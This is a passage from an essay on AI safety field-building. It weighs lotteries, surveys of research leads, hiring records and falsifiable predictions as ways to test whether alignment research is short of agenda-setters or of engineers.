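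Fellows could instead commit to theory or experiments before the lottery, so that the study compares theorists only with theorists. Each camp can then grade its own work, because any leniency will raise scores equally in both lottery groups. But advisers could no longer persuade anyone to switch areas, which may be their most valuable advice if John Wentworth is right about the field.

Setting the criteria beforehand would make it harder for graders to change their standards once they know who benefits. For example, a project might count as important if an independent group reproduces its main finding and a developer changes a test because of it. The camps would still argue over the criteria, but before they knew the results. Fixed criteria can also miss unexpected findings. If Jan Betley's team had written its criteria for a study of whether models can describe themselves, the discovery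 of emergent misalignment might not have counted as important.

Adoption by developers is easier to observe than importance, and graders could start counting it within a year or two. It also fits Shah's view that the hard part is getting ideas into a real model. But it favours legible problems and work that helps a company sell its product, and a theorist whose work might matter in ten years would score zero. Training from human feedback would score extremely well, although Richard Ngo thinks it mainly advanced capabilities.

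The best compromise is probably to draw lots within each area, publish each camp's grades separately, and record adoption too. If the adviser group did better by all three measures, the choice of graders could hardly explain the result. If the measures gave different results, readers would at least know which definition of importance the answer depended on. The trial would also need to be larger, because graders make mistakes even when they share a definition. If they recognise 70% of important projects and wrongly pass 10% of the others, true rates of 10% and 20% will look like 16% and 22%, and each group will need about 670 projects.

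### How many engineers for one agenda-setter?

One test is to survey research leads on how many engineers they would give up for one more person who can set a good agenda. This avoids the problem of grading but measures only what the leads believe. The answer is about four in the earlier square-root example, but with fixed teams and no spare lead, no number of engineers can make up for losing a lead.

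Earlier surveys of the effective altruism movement mostly asked people to trade staff for money. An early round by 80,000 Hours (2017) didn't specify whether it meant a single or an annual donation, so the median answer could have been anywhere from $77,000 to $307,000. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (80,000 Hours, 2017) reported a later round, which covered leaders at 17 organisations.

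80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, gives only limited support to the view that good priorities are scarcer than engineering. The 37 leaders surveyed could each choose up to six skills that their organisation would need and up to six for the whole movement. Over the two questions, the drive to work out what matters most and set the right priorities got 25 mentions, machine-learning and AI expertise got 30, and software development got 6. But the leaders were answering for the whole movement, including animal charities, and only one person each came from OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Andy Jones also says the need for engineers in AI safety grew with GPT-3, which came after the survey.

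Respondents to the same survey estimated how much a large funder should pay to add various people to the community. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and $1.43 million for someone who could join an AI strategy team. The means ranked the two roles in the opposite order, at $3.29 million for the safety job and $3.95 million for the strategy team, because there were only 18 respondents and a few gave very high answers.

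Six years later, Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders. Respondents rated leadership and strategy at 6.8 out of 7 for value over the next five years, and many technical skills lower. On average, they said they would want about $455,000 to make up for hiring their second choice for a senior post instead of their first. But answers about the value of a hire typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents said the questions were too difficult. Neither survey asked specifically about alignment or compared engineers with agenda-setters.

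80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* lists several reasons to distrust such figures. Most people in the 2018 survey seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. An organisation that raises money easily may be willing to give up a lot of money for almost any hire. 80,000 Hours suggested measuring the value of hires in another unit.

Measuring value in engineers would do this, but the answers may depend on how many engineers each respondent can use. In 2018, when leaders compared one hire now with two later, a few put little value on the second person because they didn't need two people with the same skills. Similarly, a research lead offered ten engineers might have work for only three. The question should specify that the new people can work anywhere in the field and that somebody will manage them.

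The comparison could also be measured in time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) asks how many weeks of progress without AI help would equal one week with it, and separates choosing experiments from implementing them. By its largely intuitive estimates, an AI system that made coding about 100 times faster would speed up progress in AI software only about fivefold, while one that could also do the rest of a top researcher's job would speed it up 25-fold. These estimates are about capabilities research, but the same question could be asked about alignment. A research lead could estimate how many weeks of her team's present work would equal one week with a second agenda-setter, and then do the same for four more engineers.

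Real offers would be more convincing than hypothetical ones. 80,000 Hours had to explain why organisations that said they valued their staff so highly weren't hiring faster, and one reason it gave was the standard advice to hire slowly. A funder could offer 40 research groups a choice between one senior adviser for a year and several engineers, varying the number of engineers at random from one to eight. If most groups chose the adviser even over eight engineers, that would be strong evidence that they felt short of research direction. Groups that already have an agenda would probably choose the engineers, so the funder should make the same offer to people who are just starting a group.

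### Vacancies and pay

Hiring records show what employers do, and researchers could start collecting them now. For each post, a researcher would record when it was advertised, when someone accepted it, the salary and any offers that candidates refused. The researcher would then compare agenda-setting posts with engineering posts at the same organisation and seniority level.

A researcher would have to follow each job advertisement from the day it is posted until it closes. Suppose half of all posts take one month to fill and the other half take eleven. On any given day, 11 out of every 12 open posts will be ones that take eleven months, so a one-day count like AIS Hiring Snapshot's will exaggerate how hard it is to hire.

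Even complete hiring records would omit people who start an organisation instead of applying to one, and engineers who transfer from other teams within AI companies. A post can also stay open because no one is available to supervise the new hire.

Pay is even harder to interpret, because teams working to make AI more capable compete for the same engineers and so influence their salaries. Changes over time in the pay gap between engineers and agenda-setters are more informative than its size in any one year. If coding agents have ended a shortage of engineers, engineers' pay should fall relative to agenda-setters' pay, unless the agents make each engineer so much more productive that employers want more engineers.

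### What would change each side's mind?

Some people in the dispute have made testable predictions. David Africa forecast that AI systems would not be reliably turning vague concerns into precise questions by September 2027. If they are, one of his main reasons for hiring people with good taste will be much weaker. Another prediction is that Connectors will become more valuable, which someone from MATS suggested checking a few months after that date. Asking the people MATS interviewed in 2025 the same questions again would make that test fairer.

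More independent research agendas would make Nate Soares more hopeful, and anyone could count them if he said which ones qualify, preferably before the count. The sharp left turn he predicts is much harder to test because he expects little further warning before it happens.

Success on current models is unlikely to persuade Wentworth. He could name a result that would, such as a method that keeps working through several large jumps in capability without anyone redesigning it.

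If Google doubled the number of engineers on Shah's team and the team's backlog shrank, but independent testers found Google's models no safer, Shah would have reason to wonder whether the backlog contained the right work. The contests for new ideas that Ryan Kidd has suggested could also test his own side's view. If research leads dropped their own plans to work on the winning entries, it would be hard for them to maintain that they already had enough good ideas.

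The organisers of a fellowship trial could ask Wentworth and Shah to approve the graders and write down, before the lottery, what result would change their minds. If neither could name such a result, the money would be better spent on the projects.
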